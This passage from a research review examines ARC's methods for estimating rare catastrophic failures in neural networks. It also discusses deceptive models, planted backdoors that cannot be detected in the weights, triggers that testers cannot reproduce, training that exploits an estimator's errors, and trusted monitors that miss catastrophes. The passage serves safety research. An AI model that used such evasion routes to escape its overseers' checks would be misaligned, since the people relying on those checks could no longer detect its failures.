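The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ sampling runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with a relative error under 30%. If $N$ were 65,536, for example, the probability would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a sampler would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one hit. These estimates are far more accurate than those for trained language models, but the results don't show how accurate the algorithm would be for probabilities a billion times smaller than $1/N$.

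These reductions are in arithmetic operations, but ARC's algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to make them fast on real hardware. The computation they need also grows faster with depth than it does for sampling. ARC does not yet know how to match sampling on random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

ARC also used its estimates to train one random network to imitate another of a different width. It reduced an estimate of the difference between them, without running either on examples. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

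The method depends on the weights being random. Each neuron in such a network adds up hundreds of unrelated contributions, so its sum approximately follows a bell curve, and the algorithm needs to track only the simplest departures from that curve. Training can make more complicated departures important, which is why ARC expects to need advice. ARC describes random networks as the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the advice at every step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

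*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extends the same approach to other random problems. These include estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of many randomly placed planes, and estimating the share of possible answers that satisfy a random logical formula. Each quantity is the average of a product, because checking each condition gives 0 or 1, and the results multiply to 1 only if every condition holds. ARC says its methods for these problems are competitive with sampling. This is relevant to rare failures because a catastrophe may also need several conditions to hold together, though the conditions in a trained model would not be random as they are in ARC's problems. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms, again for random networks.

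### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results on trained networks are much more modest. The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the ones ARC has studied most take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. ARC has tried to estimate how often three of these networks answer correctly.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
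|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

ARC checked the linear regions of the smallest network one by one. Measuring that network's error rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number it had to check.

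The network with 432 weights has too many regions for this, so ARC tried to work out what its neurons do. Five of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest number when one item is left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, which is the largest one left after removing the maximum. ARC used the same idea to design a 22-neuron network that gets 99% of the answers right.

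Even so, ARC could not turn this understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons are too densely connected to one another to separate in this way. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the small errors affect the answer. ARC says a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, would be a major research breakthrough.

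Because 95.3% accuracy is not a rare event, a few thousand samples would measure it to within about half a percentage point. ARC can therefore beat sampling on a random network with 330,000 weights but cannot yet match it on a trained one with 432. This is the strongest evidence that success on random networks may not carry over to trained ones. However, ARC did not use cumulant propagation to analyse the 432-weight network, and it does not expect to solve such cases by hand. It hopes for an algorithm that finds the structure automatically.

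### What carries over to large models

Quadratic logit decomposition would be the easiest of these methods to try on a large model. It needs only the final activations from a sample of ordinary runs, and ARC notes that it would work without change on realistic text, whereas the search methods require input tokens to be independent. Parulekar and Liu say their own results have not been tested at modern scale. All the language models in these experiments had four layers or fewer.

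Quadratic logit decomposition has a lower limit on the probabilities it can estimate. Its estimate is a share of $n^2$ combinations, so with $n$ = 65,536 runs, its smallest nonzero estimate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. It could not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻²⁰, and ARC's plan for detecting deceptive models may depend on such differences. Splitting the activations into three independent parts would lower the limit to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but would require a stronger assumption of independence. Multilevel splitting has no such limit and would reach 10⁻²⁰ in about 50 rounds, but no one has checked its accuracy below 10⁻⁹, and its estimates would depend even more on the assumed tails at such low probabilities.

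A more basic obstacle is that both methods estimate the probability of a single token, which the model calculates from one list of activations. ARC points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it. The outputs that matter are long, such as a plan an AI agent carries out over thousands of tokens, with new activations for each. No single list of activations determines whether the plan is catastrophic, so researchers would need to estimate how the activations change over the whole sequence. Cumulant propagation has the same problem, and ARC has so far demonstrated that method on simple networks that produce one output in a single pass.

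For large models, using the activations to guide sampling is currently more practical. Liu and colleagues use them to decide which unfinished responses should get more computation. The method resembles multilevel splitting, but it counts only responses the model actually wrote, so it needs no assumption about which activations are possible. On safety-related tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling, for both small and modern large models. However, the method still has to generate a bad output to count it.

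The main argument for estimating without finding a bad input is that it should work where every search fails, as with the hash function. None of the tests on language models includes such a case. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities by sampling, so each of their target tokens had to appear at least once in 4.3 billion random runs. Their test could therefore show search outperforming extrapolation, but only on events that search had a chance of finding. To test a case where search fails, researchers would have to build a failure into a trained network so that they knew its probability in advance but no search could find the input that triggers it.

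## Whether an explanation can capture the structure behind a rare failure

If no input that causes a catastrophic output has been found, an estimate of that output's probability is only as good as the network structure it takes into account. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers its own layer-by-layer methods fundamentally flawed because they can lose important structure even in a tiny network, and it gives two examples.

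### Forgetting where a number came from

Suppose $h$ is a complicated function that returns 0 on half its inputs and 1 on the other half, with no pattern that a simple analysis can find. The first layer of a network receives $x$ and passes on both $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if its result matches the value it received. The two values always match, so the network always outputs 1.

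A method that describes one layer at a time estimates 0.5. It cannot express how $h(x)$ depends on $x$, so after the first layer it represents $h(x)$ as a fair coin flip independent of $x$. It treats the $h(x)$ recalculated at the second layer as another independent flip, and two such flips match half the time. Tracking third- or fourth-order cumulants may not help, because $h(x)$ can depend on all the bits of $x$ together in a way that no small group of bits reveals.

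The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If a network calculates 30 such bits twice and fails when all 30 pairs match, the method multiplies 30 probabilities of one half and estimates a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, although the network fails every time. Testers would notice that, but probably not if this part of the network became active on only one input in a billion. The estimate would then be about 10⁻¹⁸, when the true probability is 10⁻⁹.

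ARC traces the problem to the approximation at each layer. The method implicitly assumes that the errors in different layers are unrelated, but here both layers do the same calculation. An estimator that accounted for this could treat $h(x)$ as a single coin flip wherever it appears and would correctly return 1, but it would have to describe the activations of all the layers together.

### A failure that may not exist

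Describing all the activations together creates a different problem, because the description may give some probability to combinations that no input could produce. A network that compares two copies of a number would then seem to have some chance of finding a mismatch. ARC warns that for networks that check themselves in this way, the estimates could be arbitrarily far from the truth.

The alternative is to allow only combinations that some input produces. The description then corresponds to a distribution over real inputs, and the estimate is the exact failure rate for that distribution. However, ARC's second example shows that this restriction rules out some sensible estimates.

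Suppose someone flips a coin to choose a function with $N$ possible inputs. On heads, the function returns 0 for every input. On tails, it returns 1 for a single input and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that no feasible analysis can tell which kind of function it is. The probability of a 1 is either 0 or $1/N$, with equal chances, so a reasonable estimate is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1N = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

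No distribution over real inputs can be relied on to give this answer. Such a distribution gives a number above zero only if it includes an input on which the function returns 1, and an estimator that could find such a distribution would have determined which kind of function it had. An estimator that uses a distribution over real inputs must therefore generally return 0.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems like this, each with a billion possible inputs and a billion random queries a day. About 500 of them have one input that causes a failure, and each of those fails about once a day. Estimating the failure probability as $1/(2N)$ for every system correctly predicts about 500 failures a day in total, whereas an estimate of zero predicts none. But because $1/(2N)$ is the same for every system, it doesn't show which ones to withdraw.

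ARC's tentative solution is to keep only summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, instead of describing a distribution. No actual distribution needs to have those statistics, as long as the estimator has not found a rule that they break. For example, an estimator might record that three coin flips are each always the opposite of the other two. Any two of the three pairs could be opposites, but not all three. The estimator would have to correct its records only if it had detected this contradiction. Cumulant propagation also keeps only summary statistics, but it passes them from layer to layer, so the two copies of $h(x)$ would presumably still make its estimate wrong.

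### Why no estimator can always be accurate

Logical formulas show why we should not expect accurate estimates for every network. ARC's example has five variables, each true or false, and three clauses:

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5).$$

The symbols $\vee$, $\wedge$ and $\neg$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Of the 32 ways to set the variables, 20 (62.5%) satisfy the formula. Each clause fails for one setting in eight, so treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or 67%. This is slightly too high because independence implies that some settings break two clauses at once, and none do.

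A computer can easily check the 32 settings of five variables, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. Deciding whether any setting satisfies such a formula is the 3-SAT problem, and no one knows an algorithm that always solves it efficiently. A random setting satisfies the formula with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if a solution exists, and zero otherwise. An efficient estimator that could always distinguish these cases would solve 3-SAT, and also a large class of other problems that most computer scientists think have no efficient solution.

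For a formula with $k$ clauses, the independence estimate of $(7/8)^k$ is exact as an average over random formulas. This is because, for any fixed setting of the variables, a random clause fails only if all three of its signs (whether each variable appears with a "not") are wrong, which has probability 1/8, and the clauses are drawn independently.

Formulas that someone has selected can be very different. For a formula with 100 clauses over 50 variables that never uses "not", the independence estimate is again 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. But setting more variables to true helps satisfy every clause, so the clauses tend to be satisfied together. One of ARC's refinements assumes independence only among settings with the same number of true variables, and it gives about 0.0015 for this formula, nearly 1,000 times higher.

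A single variable can also change the estimate. If it appears in 20 of 100 clauses and never with a "not", setting it to true satisfies all 20, and accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. ARC can easily correct for any one variable but has no simple way to combine the corrections. Linear regression reduces the average squared error, but it can produce probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

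A more worrying case is a formula built around a secret solution. Suppose someone chooses a secret setting of 50 variables, then draws random clauses, keeping only those the setting satisfies, until there are 500. The independence estimate is about 10⁻²⁹. The true probability is at least 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, because the secret setting satisfies every clause. An estimator could derive this lower limit from how the formula was made, without finding the secret setting.

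This is why ARC wants its estimator to know what the training process knew about how the network was selected.

Wu asks for an explanation that is "epistemically competitive" with the model, meaning that it covers all the structure the model relies on to achieve its goals. The explanation can ignore accidents. If training never meaningfully changed some part of a network, the model probably has no plan that depends on exactly how often that part returns 1, so a rough estimate based on random networks may be enough. This approach would estimate some accidental failures poorly, but Wu expects the worst catastrophes to come from models that cause harm deliberately.

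### Whether there is always a reason

ARC took its no-coincidence principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who was trying to explain why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove. No one has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, for instance, but if 11% of the digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation.

Wu gives an example in which mathematicians did find a reason. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and we might expect the two kinds to take turns in the lead as we count upwards. But among the first 10,000 primes, those with remainder 1 take the lead only once. If the lead changed at random, the chance of this would be about 1%. Mathematicians can explain this bias informally, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

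Other facts need no explanation. The first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but this would happen about half the time by chance. Hilton decides which facts need an explanation by counting how many statements of a given length there are. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and only a clear excess over that number needs an explanation.

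By the same reasoning, a network could have a one-in-a-billion failure for no reason, because training chooses among far more than a billion possible networks. The principle is more promising for failures that depend on many parts working together, because those would be too unlikely to arise by accident.

To turn this idea into a claim that someone could refute, Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies it to reversible circuits. These are networks of simple logic gates that never send two inputs to the same output. The circuits take $3n$ bits and return $3n$ bits. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. When $n$ is 10, there are about a million inputs ending in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send about 1,000 of them to outputs that end the same way. The chance that it sends none is about

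$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

which is 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for $n$ = 10.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that reverses every bit and so turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectures that such a reason always exists and that an efficient program could check it. The program would receive a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice would make the program accept the circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would make it accept.

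ARC chose this property partly because it concerns a rare event. An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that return 1 on every input, but a program could check those well enough without advice by trying a few random inputs. In the final version, a random input ending in $n$ zeros has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of revealing that a typical circuit lacks the property, so if $n$ is 100, random testing will never reveal this in practice.

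The checking program can be wrong. A circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the others has about a 37% chance of having the property. The program has to accept every circuit with the property, so ARC expects it to accept any circuit of this kind when the explanation is that those bits are untouched, including the majority that lack the property. An accepted explanation therefore shows only that the claim is plausible, and a developer would want much stronger assurance that a network never fails.

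If the conjecture required the program to reject all circuits without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a problem of a very broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that under an additional assumption, reduction-regularity, the conjecture implies versions in which the share of random circuits rejected is as close to 100% as we like. The method repeats a step that removes a fixed share of the remaining mistakes, which are circuits without the property that the program fails to reject. If the step could be repeated efficiently enough, it would eventually remove them all. Anyone who doubts that NP = coNP would then have to reject either the conjecture or the assumption that made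 the repetition efficient.

There is still little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman, an ARC researcher, reports that in experiments with small circuits generated to have the property, it was immediately clear why they had it. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for subtle reasons. ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has the property by chance.

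David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the broader principle. His main example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC must therefore believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

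### Why the finished weights may not be enough

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, people may be unable to find it. The most optimistic hope Wu considers is that there is always an efficient way to find the explanation, which he thinks is too good to be true. A weaker hope is that whenever a surprising network can be produced efficiently, the finished network can also be explained efficiently. This would be enough for ARC, because developers have limited computation for training.

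Wu thinks cryptography makes the weaker hope unlikely too. Suppose someone builds a circuit with the zeros property by adding a special rule for inputs that end in zeros. An analyst might spot the rule. But if the circuit were then scrambled using indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible, the analyst could not efficiently tell it from another circuit of the same size with the same behaviour. The only remaining trace of the rule would be whatever was visible in the circuit's behaviour.

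The explanation still exists, because whoever built the circuit could describe how they did it, but it can't be recovered efficiently from the finished code. The same may be true of a network with a hidden trigger. Wu cites work showing that, in some settings, someone can plant a backdoor (a secret input pattern that changes the output) in a classifier without leaving a detectable trace in its weights.

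Wu therefore settles for the hope behind the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle, that an algorithm with a full record of training can find the explanation. If training planted a backdoor, the record would include the steps that planted it, before anything could hide them. Wu suggests that a single step of ordinary training may be too short-sighted to plant a whole backdoor. This intuition is plausible, but no one has demonstrated it on a realistic network.

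The need to follow the model through training also limits who can use the method. Matolcsi considers a case where ARC finishes its algorithm but an AI company is still building on a model it trained years earlier. As he understands it, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Anyone who had only downloaded the finished weights would have the same problem.

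The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also does not know what form the advice should take. Mike Winer, a researcher there, suggests it may be a kind of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the random numbers would reproduce all its weights, so in one sense it describes the network completely. But running it would take as long as training did. Winer speculates that useful advice might consist of this program followed by a series of others, each longer and faster than the last.

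He calls these ideas half-baked and explains that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand." He means problems where a network has unusual structure that the estimator must learn about from advice. ARC's successes on random networks do not count, because the estimator needs no advice for them.

### Deciding what needs explaining

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appeared together in its training text. The reasons they did lie in American history, and no analysis of the weights could recover them, so an explanation has to accept some facts as given.

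It is hard to say which regularities an algorithm may accept. If it may accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", it is unclear why it may not also accept that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. The second assumption would fit all the tests and completely conceal a deceptive model.

The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. An algorithm that looked for deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model does not use, before it reached the part where the model plans to deceive. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the algorithm to the right things. Working backwards from a catastrophe detector might help in principle, but he knew of no method for doing this.

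Another researcher answered that ordinary training has the same problem and solves it. No one tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules; it learns this as training lowers the loss. Perhaps an algorithm that builds explanations could do the same. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because deception need not improve the model's performance on the training data. Training then creates no pressure to remove it, and an algorithm that learns whatever accounts for good performance is under no pressure to explain it. Average scores have a similar problem, since they barely change when an explanation leaves out a rare mechanism.

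In a 2026 reply, ARC abandoned part of the plan that Matolcsi criticised. ARC had expected to accept some facts about reasoning as given, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent, ARC wants an estimator to deduce that figure more accurately than it could by playing out games.

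ARC also no longer plans to choose which details deserve an explanation. Earlier, it imagined one estimator $G(X \mid \pi)$ that would estimate a quantity $X$ with the help of advice $\pi$. It now imagines a family of them,

$$G_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $m$ is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a random network, the advice can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes that one piece of advice of about the same size will be enough to answer typical questions about it, and a very specific question would need some extra advice of its own. The advice covers what the network learned. Unimportant details are left for the estimator to work out when it has a larger budget.

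This removes the need to guess in advance which parts of the network might be dangerous, but it makes the task much more ambitious, as acknowledged in the reply, because the advice has to account for everything the network learned. The plan has not yet worked even on the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

The reply still allows facts about the world, chosen for their simplicity. A small set of weights is enough to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the claim "this model always behaves well" refers to the whole model, so it is about as complicated as the model, and an algorithm that prefers simple facts would not assume it. This answers the example well, though there may be intermediate cases. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to include, and proposes to learn roughly those that the model learned. It has not tested this, and it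 considers explaining networks in fully specified settings, such as a computer program's environment, a harder problem that should be solved first.

Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to debate it. He also still doubts explanations that rely on goals. We often use such explanations, as when we say that a shop has food on its shelves because competent staff want it there, without knowing their delivery routes. But suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and we explain why the security camera shows the diamond by saying that a competent system wanted it to. That explanation is true whether the system guarded the diamond or let a thief take it and put a photograph in front of the lens. When Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation should contain whatever the AI system knows, but he never understood how to put this into practice.

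### What would count as progress

ARC and Matolcsi largely agree on which experiments to try next. Winer says that good toy examples in simple models of computation would be a "huge win" and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by a method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and it would give him hope for more realistic networks. A method that worked only on finding the second-largest number would impress him less, because it might depend on the details of that task.

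Evidence against the no-coincidence conjecture would be harder to recognise. If someone constructs a circuit and shows why it has the zeros property, their demonstration is itself an explanation, so it might serve as the advice. Neyman points out that this applies only to constructive arguments. A mathematician could instead show that every checking program must miss some circuit, without identifying any such circuit. ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false for a reason that bears on explanations rather than because of a flaw in how ARC stated it.

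In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new leader calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success, while he put the chance at about zero. Both estimates predate the 2026 changes. If ARC could explain a single trained network by following its training, that would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about whether explanations exist.

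## Which inputs the probability covers and what the number is used for

Even if researchers could explain a trained network completely, they could not calculate how often it will fail without knowing what inputs it will receive. Suppose a model fails on every prompt that names a certain chemical and on no others. If one prompt in a billion names it, the failure probability $p$ is 10⁻⁹, but for a user whose prompts all name it, the model fails every time.

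### When the inputs change

Let $D'$ be the distribution of prompts after release, and let $e(x)$ again be the probability that the prompt $x$ produces a catastrophic output. The failure probability after release is

$$p' = \sum_x D'(x)\,e(x).$$

If release makes no prompt more than $R$ times likelier than it was under $D$, then $D'(x) \le R\,D(x)$ for every $x$, and so

$$p' \le R\sum_x D(x)\,e(x) = Rp.$$

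With $p$ = 10⁻⁹ and $R$ = 10⁶, the probability could rise to 10⁻³. A model that answers a billion queries a day would then produce a million catastrophic outputs a day instead of one. Hilton gives such shifts as the main reason for caring about failures that are so rare in testing.

The probability rises this far only if every failing prompt becomes a million times as likely. In general, $p'/p$ is the average of $D'(x)/D(x)$ over the failures that occur under $D$. If many customers switch from asking about homework to asking about travel, travel prompts become much more common, but $p$ hardly changes if the failures come from prompts about neither. A developer who doesn't know which prompts cause failures needs a value of $R$ that holds for every prompt.

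For gradual changes in what people ask, the developer could roughly estimate $R$ by comparing old prompts with new ones. This doesn't work when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds one failing prompt $x$ can send it every time, which makes $R$ at least $1/D(x)$. If the prompt is 100 tokens long and $D$ gives each token a probability of about one in 20, $R$ is at least about 10¹³⁰, and the limit $Rp$ is useless.

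The developer cannot know in advance which prompt this will be, because attackers can experiment on the model after its release. The Alignment Research Center notes that users often bypass a system's safeguards soon after release. The developer's red team is a poor guide to what attackers will find. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to resist one method of searching for bad inputs generally gives weak protection against other methods.

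Another approach is to test on a much wider distribution. ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs or using other AI systems to modify them. At the extreme, testers could make every possible text equally likely. This limits $R$ no matter who chooses the inputs, but the limit is enormous. For texts of ten tokens, it is the number of possible texts, about 10⁴⁷, so guaranteeing a $p'$ of at most 10⁻⁹ would require a $p$ of at most 10⁻⁵⁶. If the model always picks its most likely token, $p$ can be this low only if no ten-token text makes it fail.

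A wide distribution is more useful for finding out whether a model would ever act catastrophically, as with Hilton's model that waits for 2032, than for forecasting how often it would. Wu and Hilton note that such a test would need a definition of catastrophe too demanding for the model to meet by accident. Otherwise, harmless blunders on strange inputs could make a benign model look dangerous.

### Correlations that are not in the model

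No analysis of a network can show how often prompts from real people combine particular properties. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, imagines an analysis showing that a model behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The researchers can process only 10,000 prompts, and they find each property in two of them. If the properties are independent, $p$ is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹².

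But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If one in ten of the unkind prompts also has the other two properties, $p$ is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.5 million times the estimate. There is only about an 18% chance that 10,000 prompts would include one with all three, so the researchers would probably not notice. If the properties tend to exclude one another, $p$ could be far below the estimate. In every case the researchers understand the model correctly but are mistaken about how often the three properties occur together in the prompts people write.

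According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that an estimator needs to know about such correlations only "as well as the model does". If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, its weights reflect this, and the advice should include it. If the model hasn't learned the correlation, it cannot use it to plan a catastrophe. Mike Winer of ARC gives the example of a model discovering that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If the advice is updated with each fact the model learns, the estimate should reflect the danger even if no human knows about it.

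Matolcsi considers this standard reasonable, but thinks it gives up most of the method's everyday value. A model usually has no information about how often odd prompts will make it misbehave, so an estimator limited to the model's information cannot forecast this. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He thinks there are too many unlikely ways to reach that ending for anyone to add them up. If ChatGPT can also search the internet while writing, the probability depends on what it finds.

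He also sees two possible meanings of what the model "knows". One is the expectations that training has built into its weights. The other is the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own opportunity when it plans. Finding this probability is a case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows but would otherwise withhold. Passing distributions through the network would not obviously help, because the information is in the particular run where the model plans.

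In June 2026 Winer described an approach in which researchers learn about the inputs from samples, as a statistician would, and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model. In his simplest example, each input is one number drawn from a bell curve with known variance and unknown mean. We estimate the mean from $T$ samples, then calculate the model's average output over the resulting curve. The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, as it does when we average the model's outputs on the $T$ samples, but it is smaller.

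For rare events the gain can be much greater. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0, and the model fails when the input exceeds 4.75, which happens for about one input in a million. Running the model on 10,000 inputs would almost certainly show no failures. But the same inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, which gives the failure probability to within about 5%.

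This works only if the inputs still follow a bell curve at values far beyond those we have seen. Suppose one input in 100,000 comes from a separate source that always produces numbers above 4.75. The true probability is then about 11 times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 inputs came from that source. ARC is willing to make such an assumption about the data, though not about the model, because nothing has shaped the data to deceive us. This is a good reason not to expect deliberate traps in the data, but it doesn't help us estimate how often extreme inputs occur. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

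Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution. Every quantity would then have an exact mathematical definition. However, researchers would also have to explain the generator, which would itself have learned from real data.

### A forecast or a training signal

A developer could use the estimate as a forecast to help decide whether to release a model. Suppose they expect a billion queries a day for a year and will accept a 1% chance of any catastrophe in that time. That is 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries, so $p'$ has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If they allow for an $R$ of 10⁶, the estimate under the test distribution has to be below about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far below any probability at which researchers have checked these methods on a language model.

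*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that forecasts that are too low hide real failures, while forecasts that are too high raise false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place.

ARC also wants to train the model to make the estimate lower. For this purpose the number does not have to match any real frequency, as long as the model becomes safer when it falls. In ordinary adversarial training, the red team has to find an input on which the model fails. In relaxed adversarial training, it only has to find a distribution on which the estimated probability of failure is high. If $\hat p(\theta, D)$ is the estimate for a network with weights $\theta$, the aim is

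$$\min_\theta\,\max_D\;\hat p(\theta, D).$$

In ARC's simplest version, the distributions are multidimensional bell curves. The red team chooses the mean and covariance that maximize the estimate, and the developer then adjusts the weights to lower it.

Wu and Hilton conclude that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate of its failure probability is essentially ordinary adversarial training. The estimate is a weighted average of the model's failure probabilities on the sampled inputs. Inputs on which the model has no chance of failing contribute nothing, so training lowers the estimate by making failure less likely on the inputs where the model can fail. The developer is therefore finding bad inputs and training the model on them. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to reduce.

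An estimate based on activations can be positive even when no one has found a failing input. For example, if the target output falls short of the top score by six standard deviations on average, the bell-curve method from Wu and Hilton's experiment gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The developer can lower this estimate by increasing the average shortfall or reducing its spread, using only ordinary inputs. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation-based methods even after search outperformed them. They note that latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, can also work when bad inputs are hard to find.

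Christiano makes a similar distinction in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers can adjust the training process and hope that the model will behave well in new situations, or they can define a loss for situations they cannot create in the laboratory and train the model to reduce it. ARC is trying to do the latter.

Matolcsi thinks relaxed adversarial training is promising and that people should try it with much simpler tools than ARC's. The method requires the red team to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic, and to suspect that the model might misbehave on it without having a single example. He doubts that the red team can do this. When a reader asked where the distribution would come from for ARC's method based on independent features, an ARC researcher suggested training a sparse autoencoder on ordinary inputs, or adjusting the distribution to raise the estimated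 probability of catastrophe. The researcher added that this probably wouldn't work very well in practice.

### Training on the estimator's mistakes

A network trained to lower an estimate may do so by exploiting the estimator's errors. In the bell-curve example, suppose training increases the average shortfall from six standard deviations to seven. The estimate falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹². But if the real failures come from a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion and is unrelated to the ordinary variation in scores, they will be as frequent as before.

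The problem arises even if the developer uses the estimates only to choose between finished models. Suppose 1,000 models have the same true $p$, and the developer releases the one with the lowest estimate. If the errors in the estimates' base-10 logarithms are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will typically be about 1,700 times too low. Errors with that spread are realistic for the activation-based methods that Parulekar and Liu compared. Gradient descent searches far more than 1,000 possibilities, so training could lead to much larger errors.

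A developer who has trained a model against an estimate can no longer use that estimate as a forecast with the same confidence. They would need another estimator that was not used in training and makes different mistakes. Two estimators that assume the same two mechanisms are independent could both be wrong for the same reason.

ARC hopes to build an estimator that stays reliable when a network is trained to lower its estimate. Any structure the network acquires that lowers the estimate should also enter the advice, which would keep the estimate reliable if the advice were complete. One of ARC's researchers conceded that it is hard to know whether best-guess estimates are reasonable, especially when training against them.

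A model could also produce catastrophic outputs only after a signal that no tester can produce. The estimate would then be negligible on every distribution the red team constructs. ARC acknowledges that wider distributions and better red teams will not catch every such model. It hopes to understand the inputs as well as the AI system does, so that if the system knows it will encounter a particular opportunity, the estimate accounts for this. Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal for doing so.

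### When the detector is wrong

Even a perfect estimate of $p$ is only an estimate of how often the detector $C$ returns 1. Suppose a model causes a real catastrophe with probability $h$, the detector catches a share $s$ of these, and it flags harmless outputs with probability $f$. Then

$$p = sh + f(1-h).$$

Take a deceptive model that acts catastrophically in one test run in a million and a benign model that never does.

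| Share of catastrophes caught | False alarms | $p$ for the deceptive model | $p$ for the benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | None | 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| One in a million | One in a billion | 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| None | None | 0 | 0 |

A detector that misses almost every catastrophe can still distinguish the two models if it almost never raises a false alarm. An ARC researcher said a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. But a false alarm rate of even one in a billion almost completely hides the difference between the models.

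This trade-off is difficult if the detector is a weaker, trusted AI system, as ARC proposes. ARC suggests that the weaker system could flag anything it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic, which would reduce misses but raise $f$. It could also run its own experiments to check the stronger system's claims. But it might still misclassify some harmless actions, just as an image classifier can misclassify a slightly altered picture.

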